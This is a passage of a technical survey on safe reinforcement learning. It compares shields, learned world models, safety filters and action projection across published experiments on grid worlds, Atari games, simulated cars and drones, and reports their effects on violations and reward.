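Shperberg and colleagues tested ShieldPPO in LavaGrid, a grid where an agent walks from a fixed start to a goal. About 94 per cent of episodes contain no lava. In the others, lava covers one or more tiles, most often near the end of the best route, and stepping on it ends the episode. There are about 2 × 10^25 possible lava arrangements. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a code that identifies the current arrangement. The rarest arrangements share a single code.

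The researchers hid the lava so that an agent could not apply what it learned on one tile to another. Lava on one tile might represent a dog running in front of a car, and lava on the neighbouring tile a patch of ice.

The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. Leaving aside the small rewards for other steps, an agent that steps into lava more than once for every 100 times it reaches the goal would score higher by staying still. The researchers ran each method five times.

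ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, and it was the only method that settled on the best route. All the others repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Constrained Policy Optimization found a good route, but more slowly. The most cautious method, a version of soft actor-critic that concentrates on bad outcomes, almost stopped moving. It had fewer accidents than ShieldPPO but hardly ever reached the goal. Ordinary PPO has no safety mechanism, yet it also stopped moving in most runs. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that an agent that is repeatedly penalized for the same mistakes learns to avoid movement altogether. ShieldPPO soon stops incurring penalties for the common mistakes, so it can keep exploring.

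In a second experiment, ten agents trained at the same time, each with its own sequence of lava arrangements. When they shared one table, they found the best route about ten times faster than when each had its own table, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. Without a table, they did not find a good route.

In a third experiment, the goal could be in any of three corners, and every tile had a 0.5 per cent chance of lava. ShieldPPO learned the task after 30,000 steps on average and 50,000 at worst, while the agents trained with the other methods all stopped moving.

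These conditions favour a table over a neural network, because the environment removes the network's main advantage, its ability to generalise from one danger to a similar one. The agent is also told which arrangement it is facing, information a car would not have about an emergency ahead. The fatal action is always the last one, so the agent doesn't have to work out which action caused the accident.

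### Generalising from stored accidents

Shperberg and colleagues suggest training a neural network on the table of recorded mistakes so that the guard can recognise mistakes that have not happened yet. Because the network might let a recorded mistake through, they also propose keeping the table alongside it. They did not test either version.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) instead generalise with software that builds a finite-state model from the agent's experience. The software then computes a shield from it by working backwards from failure, as Alshiekh and colleagues do with a supplied model. It regularly updates both the model and the shield while the agent trains.

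Suppose an agent in a grid next to a cliff moves right and then up in one run, and up and then right in another. The software has to infer from the runs that both routes lead to the same cell. It starts with a tree in which every sequence of actions has its own branch, then merges two sequences into one state if the same further moves had the same results after both. If the agent later falls off the cliff by moving right from that state, the shield forbids the move after either sequence, although the agent has fallen only once.

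The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two states unless the data contradict it. Early in training there is little data, so it merges states that are different, and the shield then blocks many safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if they share a long enough sequence of actions and results. The required sequence is longer when episodes are short, as they often are early in training. The shield also treats an action as safe if the agent has never tried it in that state or in one merged with it. Otherwise, a cautious shield could keep the agent from ever gathering the data needed to make the shield more permissive.

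Waga and colleagues prove that the shield prevents all violations once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. The model eventually achieves this coverage if the agent tries every allowed action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. The theorem gives no upper bound on the number of accidents before then.

The experiments compared dynamic shielding with an unguarded agent and with *safe padding*, an earlier method that also learns a model but doesn't merge states. They covered seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per method. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with violations in all seven tasks. In a car-racing task, it had 77 per cent fewer of these episodes than the unguarded agent and 70 per cent fewer than safe padding. In a small grid with a second robot that moved at random, the reduction was only 20 per cent, from 6,996 episodes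 to 5,623.

Merging is probably one reason for the advantage over safe padding. Another difference is that safe padding treats a state as unsafe if even one action there is dangerous. This often leaves it with no safe action to offer, and the agent then explores as if it had no guard.

Merging can also lower the agent's reward. In the grid with the second robot, the final policies earned an average reward of 0.07 with dynamic shielding and 0.37 without a guard. Waga and colleagues think the shield blocked useful actions because the software had wrongly grouped them with dangerous ones. The method needs a system without hidden randomness, so they removed any randomness the shield could not observe. They also sorted continuous measurements into categories. Building the shields added up to two and a half hours to a training run.

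*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes a simpler way to generalise, which needs no model of how the environment moves. When the agent has an accident, the software stores the last few states before it in a "danger" memory. States further from any accident go into a "safe" memory. A neural network, the *fear model*, learns to tell the two apart and gives each state a danger score F. The agent's ordinary Q-learning then uses a lower target:

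new target = usual target − λ · F(next state)

The *fear factor* λ determines how strongly danger counts against reward. It rises gradually from zero, so the fear model has little influence early on, when it has seen few accidents. Keeping a separate danger memory should also help prevent forgetting, and Xu and colleagues store unsafe experience separately for the same reason.

The designer has to choose how many steps before an accident count as dangerous. This number, the *fear radius*, is used instead of finding the actual cause. After the toy cart's crash, a radius of 1 marks the states at one and three cells from the wall as dangerous, and these are exactly the irrecoverable states. A radius of 2 also marks the state at six cells, where the cart could still have braked. If the radius is too small, the agent learns to fear a danger only when it can no longer escape, and if it is too large,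 the agent avoids harmless states.

Intrinsic fear changes which actions the agent learns to prefer, but it doesn't block any. The agent still sometimes picks actions at random, and no guard checks them.

### Having the accident in simulation

An agent can learn a simulator, called a world model, from its real runs and have many of its accidents there. In the method that Thomas and colleagues propose, engineers list the failures in advance. The agent practises in the model and receives a penalty when a simulated run fails. The penalty must be large enough that a dangerous action is never worthwhile.

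How large is that? Suppose a dangerous action leads to failure within H steps, whatever the agent does next. At best, the agent earns the highest reward, r_max, at each of those steps, and then pays a penalty of C at every step forever. With a discount factor of γ, its return is at most

r_max · (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − C · γ^H/(1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever. Even if it earns only the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, its return is at least

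r_min/(1 − γ)

The penalty is large enough if the dangerous action's best return is lower than the safe action's worst. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max · (1 − γ^H) − C · γ^H < r_min

and solving for C gives the condition from the first section:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps of the dangerous action. This small penalty is enough because the agent receives it at every step forever after failing. Discounted to the time of the dangerous action, the penalties total about 10 points, which is more than the most the agent can earn before the failure, 9.6 points.

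If failure can take 100 steps, the penalty C must exceed 1.73, and if it can take 500 steps, C must exceed 151. The required penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps because the agent discounts later failures more heavily.

H has to be the number of steps from the dangerous action. Thomas and colleagues define it as the number of steps from the irrecoverable state that follows, but their proof treats it as the number from the action. With their definition, the exponent should be H + 1. For H = 10, this raises the minimum penalty from 0.106 to 0.117, which makes little practical difference.

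The calculation assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action leads to. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result. Suppose the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action has an estimated return of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest estimate is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set must be large to be sure of including the true next state, so there may be no action that meets this condition.

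The actual algorithm is less cautious. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and uses their average prediction, because judging actions by the worst prediction made the agent explore too little. It simulates 10 steps at a time, starting from states the agent has actually visited, and about 90 per cent of the data for training the policy comes from these simulations. It recalculates C after every episode from the highest and lowest rewards so far.

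The researchers tested the algorithm on four simulated robots, with one, two or four legs or a humanoid body. A violation meant falling or, for the two-legged robot, touching the ground with its head. They compared the algorithm with SQRL, the model-free version of Recovery RL and two methods that penalise risk. Averaged over five runs, the algorithm earned similar or higher rewards than these methods, with a fraction of the violations.

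One reason is that an agent with a world model needs less real experience to learn a task, so it has fewer chances to fail. The penalty also helped, since the same algorithm without it learned about as quickly but had more violations. A larger penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning. As with intrinsic fear, nothing checked the agent's real actions, so it was only as safe as its current policy.

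### Checking real actions in a learned simulator

A guard can use a world model to test each action just before the agent takes it. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) calls this *latent shielding*. The world model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how these numbers change, so it doesn't have to generate whole images. Another network learns from real violations to recognise latent states that break the safety rule.

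When the agent proposes an action, the guard simulates several futures in which the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy. If the share of futures containing a violation exceeds a threshold, the guard tries other actions until one passes. If none passes, the agent acts at random.

He and colleagues tested this in two environments. In the first, an agent collected targets in a grid while avoiding red squares, and the guard simulated 20 futures of two steps each. In the second, which was much like the toy cart, a car had to drive as close as possible to the edge of a cliff without going over. At each step, the controls had a 10 or 50 per cent chance of sticking and repeating the previous action. The guard simulated at most 20 futures, up to six steps ahead.

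The guard can miss a danger by chance because it checks so few futures. With 20 futures and a threshold of 15 per cent, it intervenes only if at least four of them contain a violation. If an action has a 25 per cent chance of leading to a violation, the guard lets it through 23 per cent of the time, even if the world model is perfect.

The world model is inaccurate at the start of training, so a guard that relies on it could wrongly block every action and cause the same deadlock as an overly cautious shield. To avoid this, He and colleagues left the guard off at first. In the grid, they switched it on for every third episode after 10 episodes, every second episode after 20, and every episode after 30. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained this way earned more reward than agents guarded from the start.

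The table shows the number of violations during training, averaged over five runs. One comparison method, *bounded prescience shielding*, looked ahead in the real simulator instead of a learned one.

| Environment | No guard | Guard with learned model | Guard with real simulator | Constrained Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 | 16,455 |
| Randomly generated grids | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 | 18,705 |
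| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 | 973 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 | 3,126 |

The figures for Constrained Policy Optimization look worse than they should because its agents trained for two to five times as many steps. The comparison with the unguarded agent is fairer because both agents used the same world model and trained for the same length of time.

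In three of the four environments, the learned guard prevented between a third and a half of the violations during training. In the randomly generated grids, it prevented only 8 per cent, but the finished agent had 4.5 violations per episode, against 33.7 for the unguarded one. Testing only finished agents would therefore have made the guard look far more useful during training than it was.

In the grids, a guard using the real simulator needed to look only a short way ahead to prevent every violation. To learn a model instead, the agent first had to enter red squares hundreds or thousands of times.

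### Looking further ahead

In Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, the guard simulates 512 futures at each step. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how much this helps. To estimate a probability to within e, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, the guard needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2e²)

samples. With 95 per cent confidence, 20 samples guarantee an estimate within 30 percentage points of the true value, and 512 samples guarantee one within 6. The guarantee covers only errors from sampling. If the world model is wrong, simulating more futures just gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

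The guard was meant to keep the chance of a violation below 10 per cent. To allow for an estimation error of 9 percentage points, it overruled the agent whenever the estimated risk exceeded 1 per cent, which meant more than five of the 512 futures looked unsafe. A separate fallback policy, trained in the world model to minimise future violations, then took over.

Each simulated future lasted 15 steps, but the guard aimed to detect violations up to 30 steps ahead, or about two seconds of play. It did this by adding a safety critic's estimate of the danger beyond the last simulated step. The critic consisted of two networks, and the guard used the lower of their estimates to avoid being too cautious. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues did the opposite and always used the higher estimate.

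Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the benefit of a critic with a robot in a grid where a conveyor belt leads to a vat of acid. If the guard checks only two squares ahead, it doesn't detect the acid when the robot steps onto the belt, and by the time the acid is in range, the robot can't get off. A critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous, so that checking two squares ahead is enough.

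They trained agents on two Atari games, with and without the guard. In *Assault*, the player shoots at alien ships, and a violation occurs when a laser hits the player or the weapon overheats. In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that must not be hit or run out of oxygen and may surface only under certain conditions.

| Game | Violations without guard | Violations with guard | Best score without guard | Best score with guard |
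|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| *Seaquest* | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The guard reduced violations by 27 per cent in *Assault* and 69 per cent in *Seaquest*. Its effect on the score is unclear, since the best score rose in one game and fell in the other. The researchers trained only one agent per entry, for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and call the results preliminary. Such large reductions in violations are encouraging, but we can't tell from a single run how much of them is due to chance.

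Their follow-up paper, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also combines simulated futures with safety critics. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) write in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that the follow-up covers five Atari games and reports fewer violations and better performance.

### Planning a detour

A guard that only rejects actions can leave an agent stuck in front of an obstacle. Jin and colleagues use the agent's model of its environment to find a way around it. Their guard doesn't learn from accidents, because engineers have to supply a controller that identifies safe actions. But their experiments show how planning a few steps ahead affects the choice of a replacement for a rejected action.

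The agent uses Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also stores the result of each action and learns from simulated repetitions. When the planned route becomes unsafe within the next N steps, the guard makes a temporary copy of the agent's value table for nearby states. It simulates what would happen from there, replacing every unsafe action as it would in reality, and updates the copy with the results. The agent picks its next action from the copy, so its choice accounts for the guard blocking the direct route. At the next intervention, the guard makes a new copy, because an obstacle that blocks the way now may have moved by then.

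Jin and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid and then placed four obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a guard, the agent ran into them. With a simple guard that replaced unsafe actions with "stop", it stayed stuck in front of them. With the new guard and N = 0, it went in a loop. It reached the goal with N = 1 and N = 2, on paths that were on average 6 and 5 per cent longer, respectively, than the shortest possible one. The extra step of foresight from N = 1 to N = 2 raised the computing time per move from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds.

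In a second grid, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The simple guard did best because it stopped the agent at the gate, which soon opened. With N = 1, the agent's path was 6 per cent longer than the best one. An agent retrained with the gate initially closed took 35 per cent longer than necessary, because it had learned to go around. If the gate had opened much later, waiting would have been worse.

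Moving obstacles are harder to plan for. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the area of the grids in these experiments. A guard that had to rule out any collision would leave the agent almost nowhere to go.

### Model errors and first accidents

A world model predicts each step from its own previous prediction, so its mistakes build up. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the rest, only 74 per cent of 15-step predictions and 55 per cent of 30-step predictions are correct. Designers therefore have to weigh the errors of a long horizon against the late warnings of a short one. Thomas and colleagues could use a short horizon because a robot that has lost its balance falls within a few steps. A heavy ship or a chemical reactor can take much longer to reach a failure that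 is already inevitable.

The same problem affects newer models that predict video. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies entirely in a video world model, with a Lagrangian penalty for unsafe behaviour and no guard that blocks actions. The model predicts a short series of frames, then predicts the next series from those frames. To make the model less sensitive to its own errors, *SafeDojo* sometimes freezes the input frames during the model's training.

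An agent can't learn about a danger from simulated practice if the danger is missing from its model, and the model learns about danger from data. He and colleagues accept that an agent without prior training has to enter unsafe states before their guard can recognise them. In their experiments, the agent guarded by the real simulator never entered a red square in the grid, and its world model predicted future frames less accurately than the model of the agent with the learned guard. The researchers suggest that it had trouble representing unsafe states because it had never seen one.

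The designer also has to decide how the guard treats actions it has no data on. Waga and colleagues treat them as safe, and He and colleagues leave the guard off at first, so in both cases the agent has accidents early in training. Brorholt and colleagues assume the opposite, so their first shield usually rates every action as too risky and can only pick the least risky one. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, changes the shield more than any later one, which suggests that a fairly short early period provides most of the data this kind of guard needs.

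The agent may have fewer accidents during that period if someone else specifies what is dangerous. Thomas and colleagues let engineers define the failures, so the agent only has to learn how its body and surroundings move. In the apple-collecting arena, the contractor provided this knowledge by rating simulated clips for Rahtz and colleagues.

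## Does a guard make the agent worse at its task?

In experiments so far, guards have sometimes helped the agent and sometimes made it worse at its task. A simulated car learned to drive around a block sooner with a shield than without one. But in a small grid with a second robot, agents that learned their shield from their own experience finished with an average reward of 0.07, compared with 0.37 for agents without a guard. The effect depends mainly on how many safe actions the guard blocks and on what the agent learns when the guard overrides it.

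### How a guard can cost reward

Suppose an engineer doesn't trust the toy cart at full speed and adds a rule to its shield that forbids speed 3 everywhere. Speed 3 is dangerous only within three cells of the wall, so on most of the track the new rule blocks a safe action. The cart starts from rest 31 cells from the wall and has to stop one cell short of it. With the original shield, it can spend eight steps at speed 3 and still brake in time, and the trip takes 12 steps. With the extra rule, the trip takes 16. On a very long track, trips would take almost 50 per cent longer. With one point per cell and γ = 0.9, the highest return the cart could reach with any amount of training falls from 17.7 to 15.1.

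Guards for realistic systems are often too cautious. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a guard with a strict guarantee can allow only the actions it can verify, and it cannot verify some safe ones. To check an action, the guard typically calculates a region that contains every state the system might reach, and it rejects the action if any part of the region is unsafe. The region usually also contains states that the system could never reach, so the guard may reject a safe action because of them.

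A guard also changes which actions the agent tries. Many guards for continuous systems use *projection*, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the agent picks accelerations evenly between −1 and 1, and the guard allows at most 0.2. The 40 per cent of proposals above 0.2 all become 0.2, so the agent gets far more experience at that limit than at any other acceleration. If the guard always substitutes an emergency action, such as full braking, the agent mostly practises braking. Substituting a random safe action avoids both effects, though the action may be unrelated to what the agent was trying to do.

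Finally, an agent can lose reward by repeatedly proposing the same blocked action. Suppose the guard that forbids speed 3 brakes whenever it rejects an action, and the agent always proposes accelerating. The cart reaches speed 2, the guard slows it to 1, the agent speeds it up again, and the cycle repeats. The cart covers 1.5 cells per step on average, although it could have coasted at 2. Engineers call this *chattering*. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes it as a typical result of designing a controller without considering the guard and combining the two afterwards.

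### A guard that blocks only what it must

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a guard need not lower the return the agent eventually reaches. Their theorem is about a *perfect safety filter*, which blocks an action only if it could take the system out of the safe set. Let A_safe(s) be the actions from state s after which every possible next state lies in the safe set. When the agent proposes action a, the filter executes φ(s, a), where

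φ(s, a) = a, if a is in A_safe(s)

φ(s, a) = some other action in A_safe(s), if it is not

The *filtered environment* is the original environment with this filter built in. When the agent proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward and next state that result from φ(s, a). To the agent, this is an ordinary Markov decision process in which dangerous actions have safe effects.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every run starts in the safe set. The environment, the rewards and the filter must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. Under these and some technical assumptions, the system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever actions the agent proposes. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes of this kind also converges in the filtered environment, much as Alshiekh and colleagues argued for shields. Oh and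 colleagues add a comparison with the best policy that never fails. If the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, the same policy with the filter attached comes within ε of the best return that any perfectly safe policy can earn in the original environment.

The proof compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the best return V(s) from state s satisfies

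V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). For the best policy that uses only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over actions a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ follows a. As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter leaves every safe action alone and turns every other action into a safe one. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options. With a discount factor below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the two best returns are equal.

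The toy cart shows why this works. At six cells and speed 2, the filter turns accelerating into coasting. Suppose braking is worth 10 points in the long run and coasting is worth 12. An agent that can only pick safe actions can get at most 12. An agent behind the filter can also choose to accelerate, but this becomes coasting and is worth the same 12, so its best score doesn't change. If chattering earns less than some other safe behaviour, the best policy behind the filter doesn't chatter either.

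The comparison is with the best *perfectly* safe policy, which may earn very little reward. For the cart with unreliable brakes, that policy is to stand still, and an agent that accepted a small risk would earn more.

The theorem also doesn't cover imperfect filters. The guard that forbids speed 3 violates the condition that safe actions pass unchanged. By the same reasoning, an agent behind it can still learn the best policy the guard permits, but that policy takes 16 steps for the trip instead of 12. A filter that misses some dangerous actions violates the other condition, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

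The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning takes. It carries over existing proofs of convergence, which require the agent to keep trying all the relevant actions. Many methods that train neural networks have no such proof. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. Like a shield, the filter has to stay in place after training.

### The test on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In the *Goal* task, a small car had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the *Circle* task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall.

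The car's observations contained 72 numbers in one task and 40 in the other, far too many for a grid of states. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates the reachability value. From these they built two filters. The *value-based* filter overrules any action that the network classifies as unsafe, so it is only as reliable as the network. The *rollout-based* filter uses the check from model predictive shielding. It simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, within which the car has to come to a stop. A stationary car is safe in both tasks, so this filter is reliable even if the fallback policy is not perfect.

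The researchers trained the task policy with soft actor-critic behind each filter. For comparison, they also trained soft actor-critic without a filter, ending each run at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization. Each method had five training runs of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, the filtered agents reached about the same return as unfiltered soft actor-critic. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and reached a clearly higher return, while the agent with the value-based filter and unfiltered soft actor-critic finished with similar returns. Constrained Policy Optimization reached a much lower return within the step limit. When the researchers trained it past that limit,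 it caught up on Goal, but on Circle it stayed below the agent with the rollout-based filter.

A filter cannot raise the best possible return, because an unfiltered agent could choose the same actions. It can improve performance only by helping the agent find a good policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped more on Circle than on Goal because driving fast near the wall earns high rewards on Circle, so an unfiltered agent wastes many runs on crashes. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles, so there are fewer crashes to prevent.

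However, these figures count only violations during the training of the task policy. The extended version, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), reports that the filter's fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the step limit on Goal and 13 times the limit on Circle. It learned by trial and error, so it almost certainly crashed many times. The researchers also ran the value-based filter at several thresholds and picked the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. The reported count leaves out the violations at the other thresholds.

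Crashes while training the filter don't matter in a simulator, but with a physical car they would be real. However, one filter can serve many tasks as long as the car and the definition of failure stay the same. If training the filter causes 1,000 crashes and each new task would otherwise cause 100, the filter will have prevented as many crashes as it caused after ten tasks.

### What should the agent learn when the guard overrules it?

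When the guard replaces an action, the designer has to choose which action the training code stores with the resulting reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. Suppose the cart proposes accelerating at six cells and speed 2, the guard makes it coast, and it earns 2 points for covering two cells. With a penalty of 1 point for each intervention, the options are:

| What the code stores | Record for the cart |
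|---|---|
| Proposed action | accelerate, 2 points |
| Proposed action with a penalty | accelerate, 1 point |
| Executed action | coast, 2 points |
| Both | accelerate, 1 point; coast, 2 points |

As described earlier, the agent learns something false about the track from the record "accelerate, 2 points". But the record is accurate in the filtered environment, where accelerating at six cells makes the cart coast, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues relies on records of this kind. What the agent learns does no harm if the guard stays in place.

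Which action to store also depends on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, assume that every stored action came from the current policy, so they need the proposed action. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, can also learn from other actions, so the code may store the executed action instead.

However, storing only the executed action can leave the agent repeatedly proposing an action that the guard blocks. Suppose that at six cells, the cart's table starts with estimates of 15 for accelerating and 12 for coasting. The agent proposes accelerating, the guard makes it coast, and the code updates the estimate for coasting. The estimate of 15 never changes, so the agent keeps proposing to accelerate.

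Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid this in Recovery RL by *relabelling*. The task policy learns from the action it proposed, paired with what happened after the recovery policy took over. The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from the executed action, because both must be trained on the real effects of actions. Without relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded at lifting one block out of a group. Recovery RL uses an off-policy algorithm, so even an algorithm that can learn from executed actions may need the proposed ones.

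Krasowski and colleagues compared all four options on a simulated drone that had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs per algorithm. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the guard substituted a random safe action or used projection. These agents also got a higher reward than the average of the unguarded ones. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped with projection but lowered the reward with random replacement.

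Without penalties, random replacement also did better on average than projection or removing unsafe actions beforehand. None of the guarded agents violated the safety rule, while the unguarded ones still did after their learning levelled off. However, the drone's task suits a guard because the safe set surrounds the hovering point, so the guard mostly pushes the drone towards its goal.

### Charging the agent for corrections

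In theory, a penalty for corrections doesn't change the best return the agent can achieve, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action that the guard would have substituted. With the toy cart, the penalty only breaks the tie between accelerating and coasting at six cells. In practice, the weight of the penalty affects what the agent learns, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found with a drone.

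They trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure of eight. Their guard was a predictive safety filter. During training, the reward was

r − α · ‖proposed command − executed command‖²

so larger corrections cost more. The software also started each run in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. Other drones trained without the filter, some of them with a fixed penalty for each violation.

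The table shows the results when every drone flew its final test with the filter on. The highest possible return was 250. Jerkiness measures how fast the commands to the rotors changed, so a high value is a sign of chattering.

| Training | Return | Jerkiness | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
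| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The drone trained with neither a filter nor a penalty earned a return of 222 when it flew without the filter, so adding the filter afterwards reduced its return by about 10 per cent. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the allowed area was slightly smaller than the figure of eight. But a drone trained with the filter from the start, with α = 1, lost much less.

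A larger α made the flight smoother, but at α = 100 the return was almost back to that of the drone that had trained with neither. Returns varied by about 14 points within each row of the table, so a 4-point lead over the best violation penalty is weak evidence of better flying. The difference in training violations is much larger. The few violations that remained with the filter occurred because the researchers had softened its limits so that it could always find a plan.

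The filter also affected the speed of learning, which the theorem doesn't cover. Ordinary training took 2.5 times as many steps to reach a return of 200 as training with the filter and safe starting states. But each step with the filter took about five times as long to compute, so the filter roughly doubled the computing time in simulation. Fewer steps would probably matter more on a physical drone, where flight time and crashes are expensive.

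The researchers then flew a real Crazyflie five times with each of several policies trained in a more detailed simulation. The average return was 316 out of 375 for the policy trained with the filter and α = 1, and 264 for the one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. A policy trained with only a violation penalty reached 312, so most of the gain in return was possible without a filter. However, the penalty-only policy had broken the limits in 14 per cent of its simulated training steps, compared with 6 per cent for the filtered one.

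### When many proposals become one action

Projection also makes learning harder because it turns many proposed actions into the same executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. When the full-sized cart is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, the control barrier function lets it keep its speed but not increase it. Proposals to accelerate at 0.5, 1 and 2 metres per second squared all become 0 and earn the same reward. If the best action is to brake gently, an agent that proposes 1 cannot tell from the reward that 0.5 is closer to the best action.

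How much this matters depends on where the designer puts the projection. It can be part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem, in which case the agent has to learn its effect from experience. If it is instead the last layer of the policy network, the training software can calculate how each change in the proposed action changes the executed action.

Many algorithms for continuous actions train a critic to estimate the return after each action, then shift the policy's action in the direction in which the estimate rises. With the projection in the environment, a perfect critic would give every acceleration above 0 the same value. Its slope there would be zero, and the policy would stop improving. With the projection in the policy, the software calculates

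slope for the proposed action = (critic's slope at the executed action) × (change in the executed action per unit of change in the proposed one)

For any proposal above 0, the last factor is exactly zero. An agent that controls several things loses only the signal that would lead it straight back towards the safe range, and can still learn to move along the edge of that range.

An inaccurate critic can help when the projection is in the environment, because its estimates are rarely perfectly flat and a slight slope may remain to lead the policy back. With the projection in the policy, the gradient is zero because of the projection's geometry, regardless of the critic's errors. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage in this second design, although they also prove that both designs have the same best possible return.

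The experiments covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, steadying a drone, guiding a point past obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, an algorithm that uses the critic's gradient to update the policy, putting the projection in the environment gave clearly better returns than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two designs were close. Some runs with the projection in the policy never converged to a good policy.

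The choice of design made no difference with A2C. This algorithm picks actions at random and makes a proposal more likely if it turned out better than expected, so it doesn't use the critic's slope with respect to the action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this makes its updates identical in both designs.

The usual remedy is again to charge the agent for corrections. With the projection in the environment, the code subtracts the penalty

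w · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

from the reward. The cart then loses more by proposing 2 than by proposing 0.5, so the critic has a slope that points back towards the safe range. With the projection in the policy, a penalty in the reward can't cancel the zero in the calculation. Designers instead add the distance directly to the policy's training objective. That pulls the proposal only as far as the edge of the safe range, where the distance reaches zero, even if the best action lies further inside.

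Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic that predicts all future penalties after a proposal. With this critic, the agent can learn to avoid situations that lead to many corrections later, and in their illustration the critic moves the policy's action into the interior of the safe range. In experiments with TD3, both the direct distance term and the second critic improved the projection-in-policy design on all four tasks. On each task, at least one of them matched or outperformed projection in the environment with a penalty. The simpler design, with the guard in the environment and a penalty for corrections, is therefore a reasonable default, but the projection-in-policy design can match it if the designer deals with aliasing.

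These results are for the best of four values of w in each case. The choice of w matters because larger penalties sharply reduced the pendulum's return when the projection was in the environment. Penalties also slightly worsened A2C's results in the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. Unlike the hovering drone, an agent in this task has to work near the edge of the safe set to do well.

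### How to measure the trade-off

A single number may not show whether a guard works by preventing accidents or by preventing activity. Thananjeyan and colleagues rank methods by adding 1 to both the number of successes and the number of violations, then dividing the first total by the second. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations therefore scores the same as one with 9 successes and no violations, though neither a delivery company nor a hospital would consider them equally good. Counting only violations is no better, because in LavaGrid the learner that almost stopped moving had fewer accidents than the one that found the best route.

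Results from only one guard setting can mislead, even if they include both return and violations. In the gravity environment, the agent earned the highest reward with the shortest horizon, but almost half of its runs failed. With the longest horizon, hardly any runs failed, but the agent earned very little reward. A study that reported only one of these horizons would make the guard seem either almost useless or very harmful to the agent's performance.

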